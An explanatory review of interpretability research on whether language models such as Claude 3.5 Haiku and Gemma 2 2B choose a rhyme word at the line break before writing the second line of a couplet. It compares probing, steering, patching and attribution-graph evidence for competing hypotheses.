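# Testing whether language models choose a rhyme word before writing the line

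## What it would mean to plan a rhyme, and how to look for it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol such as a line break. Each new token joins the text from which the model predicts the one after it. These models can write passable rhyming verse. A couplet is two lines whose last words rhyme, so the words of the second line have to lead sensibly to a word that rhymes with the end of the first. A poet may well choose the rhyme first and then build the line to reach it. Whether a language model does anything similar is a question about its internal computation, since the finished couplet can look the same either way.

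*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, has candidate rhyme words active at the line break, before it writes the second line. Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in other models, mostly with methods that need less compute, and their results conflict.

### How a transformer produces a line

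Almost every current language model is a transformer. For each token of the text so far, a transformer computes a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the vector has 5,376 entries and the stack has 62 layers, according to *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a study of rhyme in open models. Researchers call these internal numbers activations and the running vector at one token position the residual stream. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added.

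Attention heads and MLP layers make those contributions. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each earlier position a weight, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at its own position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single position on the information already there. If a head brings in the word "fright", an MLP layer can derive further information from it, such as the "-ight" sound or a set of words that share it. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

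Each position in the text can receive information only from earlier positions, so the activations at the line break are complete before the first word of line two exists. Every later position can attend to those activations, but it can attend to "fright" at the end of line one just as well. A transformer therefore needs no foresight to rhyme, because an attention head at the second-to-last word of line two can retrieve information directly from "fright".

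### Three ways to arrive at "night"

Ma and Rui illustrate the task with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the continuation "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The first rhyme word is "fright," the second is "night," and a newline token marks the line break between them. Both words belong to the "-ight" rhyme family, which contains all the words that rhyme with them.

On the simplest account, late lookup, the model writes "and hoped that dawn would end the" for its meaning alone. Near the end of the line, attention heads retrieve the sound of "fright", and the model picks a word that both fits the sentence and rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues call this improvisation and expected to find it. If this account is right, nothing stored at the newline token affects the rhyme, and the middle of the line makes "-ight" endings more likely only by luck or because of its topic.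 We would also expect the model to sometimes write a line that no rhyming word can finish.

Under the carried-sound hypothesis, the model instead computes the "-ight" sound at the newline token, and later positions read it from there. The model chooses among "night", "light" and "sight" only when the line is nearly done. The hypothesis predicts that if a researcher replaces the stored sound with "-ear", the line will end in "near" or "appear", whichever better fits the sentence so far.

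The early-word hypothesis is the strongest claim. On this account, the model already represents "night" at the newline token, perhaps alongside one or two other candidates, and writes the line to lead up to it. It would then write "dawn would end the" because that phrase makes "night" almost inevitable. Suppressing "night" at the line break should change the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, and inserting an unrelated word such as "green" should produce a line that ends in "green", even if it doesn't rhyme.

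The method could vary between couplets, even within a single model, and between models. In one awkward case, the model chooses "night" early but stores it at the position of "fright" instead of at the line break. The boundary between those positions also varies, because Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models treat the comma and the line break as one token, whereas Gemma models keep them separate.

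Two papers at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, define forward and backward planning similarly. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, a representation that encodes properties of a later goal token. Backward planning is using that representation to generate the tokens in between. Planning is successful when the representation causes the goal token to appear and the tokens in between make it more likely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes causation in the definition of planning itself. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to output a specific token or concept more than one step later, and backward planning requires the same representation to cause a context that "licenses" that token. This definition roughly matches what Maar and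 colleagues call successful planning. The causal definition is more useful, because without it any trace of a rhyme sound would count as a plan.

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so the early representation did not influence the word leading up to "Austin". Late lookup involves neither kind of planning in the causal sense, at least from the newline token. Carried sound involves forward planning for a rhyme family. Only the early-word hypothesis requires both kinds of planning for one particular word.

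Maar and colleagues measure backward planning with a regeneration test. They take a second line that the model has written, delete its last word, remove the first line so that nothing signals a rhyme, and have the model complete the line. If the model completes "and hoped that dawn would end the" with "-ight" words more often than it does lines written for other rhymes, then the earlier words in the line make that rhyme more likely. Topic could also explain this result, because fright, dawn and night are related in meaning whether or not anything rhymes. Repeating the test after pushing the model towards a rhyme that the first line didn't suggest helps to rule this out. In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B follows a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs well before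 the last word.

### Probes, steering and patching

Tests on open models rely mainly on three techniques, and a toy example shows how they relate. In this example, the residual stream at the newline token holds two numbers instead of several thousand. They average (3, 1) after first lines in the "-ight" family and (1, 3) after first lines in the "-ear" family.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations without changing the model. The researcher runs the model on many first lines, records the activations at one position and layer, labels each recording with the rhyme the model went on to write, and fits weights that predict the label. In the toy case, the probe can subtract the second number from the first. A positive result means "-ight" and a negative one "-ear". A new line with activations (2.5, 1.2) scores 1.3, which the standard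 logistic formula converts into a 79 per cent probability of "-ight". Ma and Rui's probes do this for every word in the vocabulary at once by computing softmax(W**h** + **b**), where **h** is the activation vector, W and **b** are the fitted weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Steering changes the activations while the model writes. The researcher subtracts the "-ight" average from the "-ear" average to get a steering vector, here (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2). Maar and colleagues multiply theirs by 1.5 because a slightly larger change gave more consistent results. In the toy case, adding (−3, 3) to (2.5, 1.2) gives (−0.5, 4.2), which is well on the "-ear" side. The model then writes its second line without further intervention, and the researcher counts how often the line ends in the new rhyme.

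Activation patching uses activations from a single run instead of an average. The researcher runs the model on a line ending in "fear", saves the activations at one position, say (0.9, 3.1), and puts them in place of (2.5, 1.2) during a run on the "fright" line. Ma and Rui did this with these two words, and one patched line ended "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though that word was not in the prompt. As controls, they inserted zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither control produced "-ear" rhymes at a notable rate, so the new rhyme did not come from disruption alone.

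That example patched the first rhyme word in one of the lowest layers, so it cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. Overwriting "fright" with "fear" so early effectively edits the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with "fear". The newline token is a better place to test. Ma and Rui call a position and layer a causally active planning site if patching there substantially redirects the output towards the other rhyme, and the hypotheses make different predictions about whether the newline token is such a site.

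| Test | Late lookup | Carried sound | Early word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the rhyme family at the newline token | may succeed | succeeds | succeeds |
| Steer or patch the rhyme at the first rhyme word | rhyme changes | rhyme changes | rhyme changes |
| Steer or patch the rhyme at the newline token | no effect | rhyme changes | rhyme changes |
| Suppress or insert one word at the newline token | no effect | at most the sound shifts | that word disappears or appears |
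| Regenerate the last word without the first line | topic alone favours the rhyme | weak pull towards the rhyme | strong pull towards the rhyme |

Real results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. A model that fails the newline test may still have stored a chosen word at "fright". If it passes when the patch swaps rhyme families, it could be carrying either a sound or a word, because patching replaces the whole vector. Ma and Rui also note that their own method might find a representation that influences the output when a researcher inserts it but plays no part when the model writes undisturbed.

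### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. In the toy case, suppose every later attention head reads from "fright" and none reads from the newline token. The probe would work just as well, but steering at the newline token would have no effect.

This could easily happen with rhymes. Ma and Rui point out that if attention heads at the newline token attend strongly to the first rhyme word, information about its sound will accumulate at that token whether or not any later computation uses it. The probe may even learn the rhymes itself. If its training data contains enough couplets in which "night" follows "fright", a classifier that can recognise "fright" will learn to predict "night", even if the model has not represented "night". Researchers have long had a similar worry about probes. Elazar and colleagues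 (2020) recount in *Amnesic Probing* that earlier researchers trained probes on consistent but meaningless labels for words, and the probes often did well because the activations identify the word. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that models encode linguistic properties even when the task does not require them.

Hanna and Ameisen add that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet nobody would say that counting in twos takes a plan. In an experiment, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a small nonlinear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four common animals would appear. On Llama 3 8B, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every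 layer. Then they replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than one case in ten, and usually the original animal did not change. They acknowledge that several representations might jointly determine the animal, in which case replacing the activations at one position would not be enough. Even so, the patching found far less control than the probe's success had suggested. Ma and Rui report the same discrepancy for couplets. In most of their models, the rhyme can be read from the activations at the line break, but patching those activations has almost no effect.

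Low probe accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that it may mean the information is missing or only that a linear classifier cannot extract it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) turns both cautions into rules for studying what models represent before they act. Recoverable information need not guide the output, and a failed detection shows only that one method did not find the information, which may still be present.

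### Features and replacement models

Probes and steering vectors find only what the researcher thought to look for. The method behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku result instead starts by breaking activations into parts, without a target chosen in advance. Individual neurons don't work well as parts because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network whose units stay at zero most of the time. Each unit, called a feature, usually becomes active on one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or an "-ight" ending.

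A transcoder is a network of this kind that stands in for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input **h**, computes feature activations **z** = f(W<sub>enc</sub>**h** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>), and predicts the layer's output as W<sub>dec</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises using many features at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed how to trace computations with transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, using the small model GPT-2 among others. In a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million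 features.

Swapping all the MLP layers for transcoders gives a replacement model that roughly approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms for the transcoders' errors and hold the attention patterns (which positions each head reads from) at their original values. The corrected version matches the original model's output exactly, but only on that prompt.

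An attribution graph maps which features influenced which others and the output. An edge's strength is the activation of the source feature times the weight of its connection to the target. If an "-ight" feature has activation 2 and connects to a "night" feature with weight 0.6, it contributes 1.2. Another 0.5 from a feature for darkness would bring the "night" feature's input to 1.7. These graphs can separate carried sound from an early word more directly than swapping rhyme families can, because they show whether the features at the newline token stand for a sound or for "night" in particular. They are weaker for testing late lookup because, with attention patterns held fixed, a graph can show that information came from "fright" but not why a head looked back at that moment, which is central to the late-lookup account.

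A graph describes the replacement model, and the original network may reach the same output in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can put a list into the same order by different steps. He uses a tiny network that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. When one data point made up 5 per cent of the training examples, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised that point and produced its whole answer. The outputs were right, but the original network contained no such mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a many-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. A real chain from "fright" to "-ight" to "night" might therefore appear in the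 graph as separate one-step paths, with the intermediate sound missing.

A feature can also be absent from a graph because the transcoder never learned it. The 30-million-feature transcoder still had a normalised reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, so the absence of a "night" feature at the line break is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the word there.

Lindsey and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses, which they test in the original model by suppressing or inserting features and observing what changes. Some of these tests are weaker than they look because their procedure holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features below that layer match the graph. Effects on the words the model goes on to write are not guaranteed to match, and they give those effects the most weight.

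## Claude 3.5 Haiku: rhyme candidates at the line break

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step. Most of the detailed evidence for planning comes from this one couplet. Other researchers later gave the same couplet to Gemma 2 2B and Claude Opus 4.6.

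"Grab it" suits this test because it has few rhymes. Once the second line has reached "starving", the model assigns a probability of 81 per cent to "rabbit" and 19 per cent to "habit", so a researcher knows which words to look for at the line break. However, the poem mentions a carrot, which is associated with rabbits regardless of rhyme, so a "rabbit" feature at the line break could reflect the poem's topic rather than its rhyme.

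### The graph traced back from "rabbit"

The researchers traced the output "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. Much of the important activity was on the newline token. Under late lookup, features for sound and meaning should instead combine at the end of the line, just before the rhyme.

Before the second line begins, features on "it", at the end of line one, activate features for words that rhyme with an "eet", "it" or "et" sound, and these activate features for specific candidates, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features have positive edges to a group of features on "starving", the last word before the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues label this group "say 'rabbit'" because it pushes the model to output that word. The graph therefore contains features for both a rhyme sound and specific words at the line break, as the early-word hypothesis predicts.

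The "rabbit" features on the newline token seem to be the ones the model uses whenever it reads about rabbits. Similarly, a "green" feature taken from another poem is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, even when the word is misspelled. Nothing about these features marks them as plans, but the "rabbit" features are interesting because they become active before either "rabbit" or "habit" has appeared in the text.

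The full graph is much messier than this path. Some features promote the earlier sounds of a possible ending, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". One late feature becomes active just before "rabbit" and lowers the word's score, which Lindsey and colleagues tentatively attribute to a mechanism that regulates the model's confidence. They also sorted features into groups by hand, but they fixed the labels and groups before measuring any interventions, so they could not redraw the groups to suit the results.

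### What the graph holds fixed

An attribution graph treats three parts of the computation as given, including the attention patterns, so the graph for "rabbit" doesn't show why the heads at "starving" read from the newline token. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should complete with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which a head attends to that name because it came after "Aunt".

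Before a layer reads the residual stream, the network normalises the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. The graph also keeps this divisor fixed at its value from the original run. Fixing the divisors and attention patterns reduces each edge to a simple multiplication.

The remaining fixed part is the correction for the transcoder's errors. It appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs of their own. If some of the choice of "rabbit" depended on information the transcoder had missed, the graph would show that contribution coming from error nodes, but not what caused it.

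Ameisen and colleagues measured how well such graphs predict the behaviour of the underlying network. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded the effect on downstream features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and effect in the network was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which connections matter.

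In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the network, then compared the resulting changes in activations one layer later. The cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the two changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Most of that error comes from direction, because even with the best possible length, a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 times the squared size of the real change.

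The discrepancies grow over later layers, and the predicted size of an effect becomes inaccurate much faster than its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors cause the errors in size. These layer-by-layer figures come from their 18-layer research model, so the numbers for Claude 3.5 Haiku could differ. The graph's predictions are least reliable for long paths that end close to the output, such as the path of several steps from "it" to the output "rabbit".

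### Changing a feature inside the network

The experiments take place in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, by a procedure called constrained patching. To suppress a "rabbit" feature at the newline token, a researcher would:

1. Run the model normally and record the output **y** of each MLP layer at that token, along with the feature's activation a.
2. Choose a multiplier M for the feature and a range of layers in which to apply it.
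3. Replace the feature's contribution to each layer in the range. If the feature writes the vector **d** to a layer, that layer's output becomes **y** + (M − 1)a**d**.
4. Hold the MLP outputs at these values up to the end of the range, then let the network compute the remaining layers for itself.

Suppose the feature has an activation of 2 and the researcher sets M to −10. The activation becomes −20, so each MLP output in the range shifts by −22**d**. To inject an inactive feature, such as "green", the researcher chooses an activation and adds the corresponding vectors.

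Holding the outputs in place avoids counting the same effect twice. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. If a researcher added its vector at every layer while the model ran, the addition at layer 11 would change layer 12's output, which would then receive its own addition as well. The disadvantage is that a change can have knock-on effects only in the layers above the range, not within it.

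Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B will fall almost automatically, because with attention frozen the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge between them in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free". Changes in C and the word are more informative. In the couplet, suppressing the "it" sound features cut the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of their normal activation, but that drop may be little more than the automatic effect, a weakness that changes in the model's written words don't share.

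Several choices make the interventions more forceful than deleting a feature. Ameisen and colleagues usually try different layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features to large negative values, because setting them to zero changes too little, and they inject features well above their usual activations. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the extra force makes up for the rest. The extra force could also push the network into states it never reaches when it writes normally.

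Freezing attention might also exaggerate the importance of the line break. With "rabbit" removed, a model whose attention was free to change might attend more to "grab it" and recover a rhyme that way. With frozen patterns, the heads can attend to "grab it" only as much as they did in the normal run.

### Suppressing and inserting rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues changed features on the newline token and measured the results in two ways. They first kept "His hunger was like a starving" fixed and looked at how the model would finish it. They then let the model write the whole second line, sampling it 500 times for each intervention. The table lists the most common endings.

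| Change at the newline token | After "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word of a newly written line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% | it 30%, then gift, bit, hit, lift and swift at 1% each |
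| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

Suppressing "rabbit" alone gives the clearest evidence for the early-word hypothesis. With the beginning of the line fixed, "habit" rises from 19 to 95 per cent, even though "a starving habit" makes little sense. If the newline token had encoded only a sound, it would not have been possible to remove "rabbit" and leave its rhyme in place.

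The sound features also affect the last word. Without the "it" sound, the model still ends the line with a hungry animal, but it is a jaguar or a cobra, which doesn't rhyme. Adding an "ee" sound produces a chimpanzee, a flea or a monkey. The sentence so far leads the model to an animal, and the sound at the line break helps select which one, much as the carried-sound hypothesis predicts. The two hypotheses are hard to distinguish for this couplet because the model appears both to store a sound and to have chosen words that fit it.

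These results also suggest that "rabbit" was not active at the line break only because of the carrot. If it were, we would not expect removing a rhyme sound to change the ending to "jaguar". "Habit" also has no obvious connection with carrots. The topic may well have contributed, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model uses both meaning and rhyme to find its candidates. After they suppressed "rabbit", one of the lines the model wrote was "The rabbit knew he really craved it", where the word no longer ends the line but is still the subject.

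Normally, 34 per cent of the newly written lines end in "it", with phrases such as "stab it" that repeat the last word of line one. After the researchers suppress both "rabbit" and "habit", 30 per cent still do, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 samples. This way of rhyming evidently doesn't depend on the two candidate features. The model might plan "stab it" through features that the transcoder missed, or it might choose the verb late in the line. The graph started from "rabbit", which ends only 22 per cent of sampled lines, so it gives little evidence about the others.

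When "rabbit" is unavailable, the share of newly written lines ending in "habit" falls from 34 to 26 per cent, while the share ending in "it" rises to 44 per cent. The "habit" features were still at 98 per cent of their normal activation. The large swing to "habit" in the middle column of the table is therefore partly due to the fixed beginning of the line, which had left the model with only two serious options.

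Removing the "it" sound leads to endings such as "blabber", "grabber" and "lab", which all keep the "ab" of "grab". This suggests that the suppression removed only part of the rhyme's sound, which fits the full graph, where extra features promote earlier sounds of a possible rhyme.

### The line break against every other position

Because the graph points to the newline token, Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the position of the steering mattered. They steered "rabbit" and "habit" down and "green" up at each prompt token in turn, then measured the probability that the model would end the line with "green". Steering at the newline token raised that probability, but steering at any other token had no effect, even at the words immediately before the rhyme.

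Pure late lookup does not predict this pattern. The result also shows that the "green" feature doesn't act as a general instruction to write "green" as soon as possible. If it did, it should have worked best just before the last word.

The suppression probably contributes less to the comparison than it seems to. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only on the newline token, so if the researchers multiplied the features' activations, as they did in the other experiments, suppression had no effect at other positions. The sweep would then mainly test where the model can pick up an injected "green". Because attention is frozen, an injected word can affect later tokens only through the attention patterns from the normal run. A flat result at some position could mean that later heads pay little attention to it, and a strong result at the newline token suggests that later heads already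 attended to that token in the normal run.

A sharp peak could also mark the position where almost any injected feature has the most influence. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that random features produce such peaks in small open models, although much lower ones. Those peaks are mostly at the very end of the prompt, where a feature can directly affect the next word. A direct effect doesn't explain the peak in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where six words separate the line break from the rhyme and the effect has to travel through attention. Newline tokens may still be unusually influential in general. Lindsey and colleagues mention several other cases in which a model stores important information on line breaks and punctuation.

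The sweep covers a single poem. Jacopin also objects that the original work documents no steering strength. This is true of the position sweep, but the other interventions are labeled with their strengths. Most features were suppressed at −10 times their activation, and "green" was injected at 5 or 15 times a maximum baseline value. Without the sweep's strength, it is hard to judge whether stronger steering would have worked at other positions.

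### Writing towards the last word

Lindsey and colleagues looked for backward planning by computing another graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contains the same "rabbit" features on the newline token. These promote a group of features for comparisons ending in a noun, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a", and that group helps produce "like".

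The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" at the newline token and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The new wording suits its ending, since "powerful" goes with "habit" about as well as "starving" goes with "rabbit", and the line no longer makes a comparison. This directly demonstrates backward planning, although the evidence is one continuation without the suppression and one with it.

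The "green" experiments offer broader support. When the model had to continue from "starving", the three most common endings with "green" added up to 41 per cent, and two of them needed an extra noun to fit the colour in. When it could write the whole line, "green" came last in 73 per cent of samples, even though the researchers injected the feature at a third of the strength. Lines such as "freeing it from the garden's green" lead up to the word, which the original line about hunger could not do. The two tests also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" by different amounts, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a higher figure for whole lines is what one would expect if the model prepares for its ending.

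Some of the changes in wording look like side effects of the interventions. Lindsey and colleagues print six sample lines for the experiment that suppresses both "rabbit" and "habit". All six begin with a lower-case word starting with "de" ("delighted" twice, "debating", "delicious", "delightful" and "debated"), whereas the normal lines begin with capitals and vary in their first words. A plan for the last word doesn't explain these openings, so the intervention must have disturbed something else at the start of the line. Three of the six samples for the "green" injection have the same kind of opening. The lines written after suppressing "rabbit" alone look normal, so that experiment is more convincing evidence that the planned word shapes the words before it.

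### Twenty-five more poems

A project page on Manifund, a platform for funding research, proposed a study of planning in poetry on the grounds that Anthropic had offered a single piece of evidence from a single prompt. That is nearly true of the experiments so far, but Lindsey and colleagues did run one test more widely. They injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

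If every poem received each word once, that would be 35 successes out of 50, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 81 per cent. The scoring may also have been slightly generous, because one line printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare" instead. That line suggests that the feature can act through the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

The successes generally read as natural English. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit", it described the light falling on "the path of a lone white rabbit". A poem about a bot named Claude ended with the bot trying "to be helpful and green". The model seems able to write a line that leads to the word injected at the line break in many poems, including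 ones where the word fits poorly.

It is less clear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku normally has a rhyme word in mind at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. With a perfect transcoder, the share of poems with a visible plan might rise to nearly all or stay at about half.

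The injection test slightly supports the missing-features explanation. The researchers chose the 25 poems at random, and the injected word determined the ending in well over half of cases, so the model's ability to use a word at the line break is probably not limited to the poems in which they could find one. But a model could have that ability and still improvise when no word is injected.

The way the published cases were selected adds to the uncertainty about how common planning is. Across all the subjects they studied, Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in some contexts, and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect. The carrot couplet is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it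 doesn't show how often the model does so.

### Controlling an ending and choosing a rhyme

Because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light", the moonlit line shows that a feature at the newline token can control the last word. But the researchers chose "green" from outside the poem and injected it there themselves. However many such injections succeed, they can't show how the model gets from "light" to "night" without intervention.

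If attention heads also looked up the sound of "light" near the end of the line, they should have pulled the ending back towards a rhyme such as "night" or "bright". In most of the 25 poems, any such pull was too weak to keep the injected word out. The model may usually settle the rhyme at the line break and do little checking later, but it is equally possible that an abnormally strong "green" signal overwhelmed a late lookup that normally works.

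Suppression is closer to the normal process because it removes features that the model had activated by itself. Replacing one rhyme sound with another is also closer, because the model then has to produce its own matching word, as it did with "chimpanzee" and "glee". Together with the graph, these experiments make a reasonable case that in the carrot couplet Claude 3.5 Haiku went from a sound to a pair of candidate words at the line break and then used those words to write the line. The published tests of that full sequence cover only one first line, which has exceptionally few rhymes. A first line ending in "light" would have dozens of possible rhymes, and the model might be less likely to settle on one so soon.

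Nobody outside Anthropic can run the missing experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights and its 30-million-feature transcoder are private. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) therefore describes the finding as a single-lab observation until other researchers reproduce it on independently trained models. Anthropic published an interactive version of the graph in which readers can inspect the "rabbit" and "habit" features and follow their connections, but they cannot change a feature and see the model write a different line.

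## Gemma 2 2B: the same couplet with no plan found

Researchers outside Anthropic can run this kind of experiment on open models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) appeared five months after the Claude 3.5 Haiku result and repeated the carrot couplet test on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters and 26 layers. The test used the Instruct version, which Google trained further to follow requests. Given the first line of the couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

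"Habit" is also one of the two words active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break. If Gemma 2 2B worked the same way, a feature for "habit" should be active on the newline token and shape the next line. Nainani and colleagues found no such feature and concluded that Gemma improvises the rhyme.

### Two criteria for a plan

The features came from a public set of sparse autoencoders, with 16,384 features per layer and about 426,000 in total. Unlike a transcoder, a sparse autoencoder takes an MLP layer's output as input and rebuilds it from a small number of features. Each feature has a decoder direction **d**, the vector it contributes when active.

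Their definition of planning relates a feature at one layer and token position to both the next token the model will write and some later token, such as "habit". The feature must meet two criteria.

The first is future-token encoding. Multiplying **d** by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into scores, scores every token in the vocabulary. The feature passes if the later token is among the K highest-scoring. The paper doesn't give K for the couplet, but its programming examples use the top ten.

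The second is precursor influence. The researchers subtract α**d** from the residual stream at the feature's layer and position, where α is a positive number that sets the strength, and let the model write on from there. The feature passes if, for some α, all of the following happen:

- the next token changes
- at least one token between the next token and the later token changes
- the later token disappears from the output

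Suppose the researchers subtract a "habit" feature at the newline token, just before the model writes "A". The feature passes the test if the line becomes "The sweetest snack he ever had", but fails if it becomes "A tasty treat, a crunchy rabbit", because only the ending has changed.

The definition therefore requires both forward and backward planning by a feature that points to one particular word, which is close to the early-word hypothesis. A feature that encodes the later word but affects the output only at the position just before that word counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided if the later word is already in the prompt or if steering produces nonsense.

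### The search

Testing every feature at every position would take too long. A 100-token text offers more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position (the paper prints 4.2 million, apparently a slip). Nainani and colleagues narrow the search in five steps, which they repeat for each token the model writes:

1. They find a circuit for the next token. Starting with the most influential features, they collect the smallest set that recovers at least 60 per cent of the model's original output for that token when they set all other features to zero.
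2. They keep the features in the circuit that pass the encoding test for some later token.
3. They group features that point to the same later token into clusters, with about 50 in each on average, and subtract all the decoder directions in a cluster at once. They try several strengths and keep the clusters that show precursor influence.
4. They work backwards through the positions where a surviving cluster is active, removing one feature at a time, to find the earliest moment at which the plan has an effect.
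5. They test the remaining features just before the later token itself. Those that have an effect only there count as improvisation.

The first step requires an estimate of each feature's influence. Measuring it exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers calculate how sensitive the next token's probability is to the feature at ten points between zero and its normal activation, then multiply the average sensitivity by that activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the average sensitivity is 0.05, removing it should lower the probability by about 0.1.

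The search has an advantage over an experiment at the line break alone because it covers every earlier position. It could also detect a plan for "habit" stored on "it" or on the comma.

### How Gemma arrived at "habit"

Nainani and colleagues ran the search for all six tokens before the rhyme, from "A" to "crunchy", and found no feature that met both criteria at any of them. (The paper lists "tasty" as the sixth token, but it is the second.)

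Nainani and colleagues then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand. It contains about 26,000 feature instances, counting a feature once for each position where it appears. One group of features is active on sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another on expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" matter only at the final token. Unlike in Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing them doesn't change the words in the middle of the line. Their working hypothesis is that cues from sound and meaning combine late to select the rhyme.

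This is how late lookup should work. The compulsion features also suggest why the model preferred "habit" to "rabbit", since having to grab a carrot could be called a habit. The word "crunchy" fits late lookup too, because it describes a carrot much better than a habit, as if the model had kept to its topic and then needed a noun that rhymed. However, one odd adjective is weak evidence, and a model could plan a word and still lead up to it badly.

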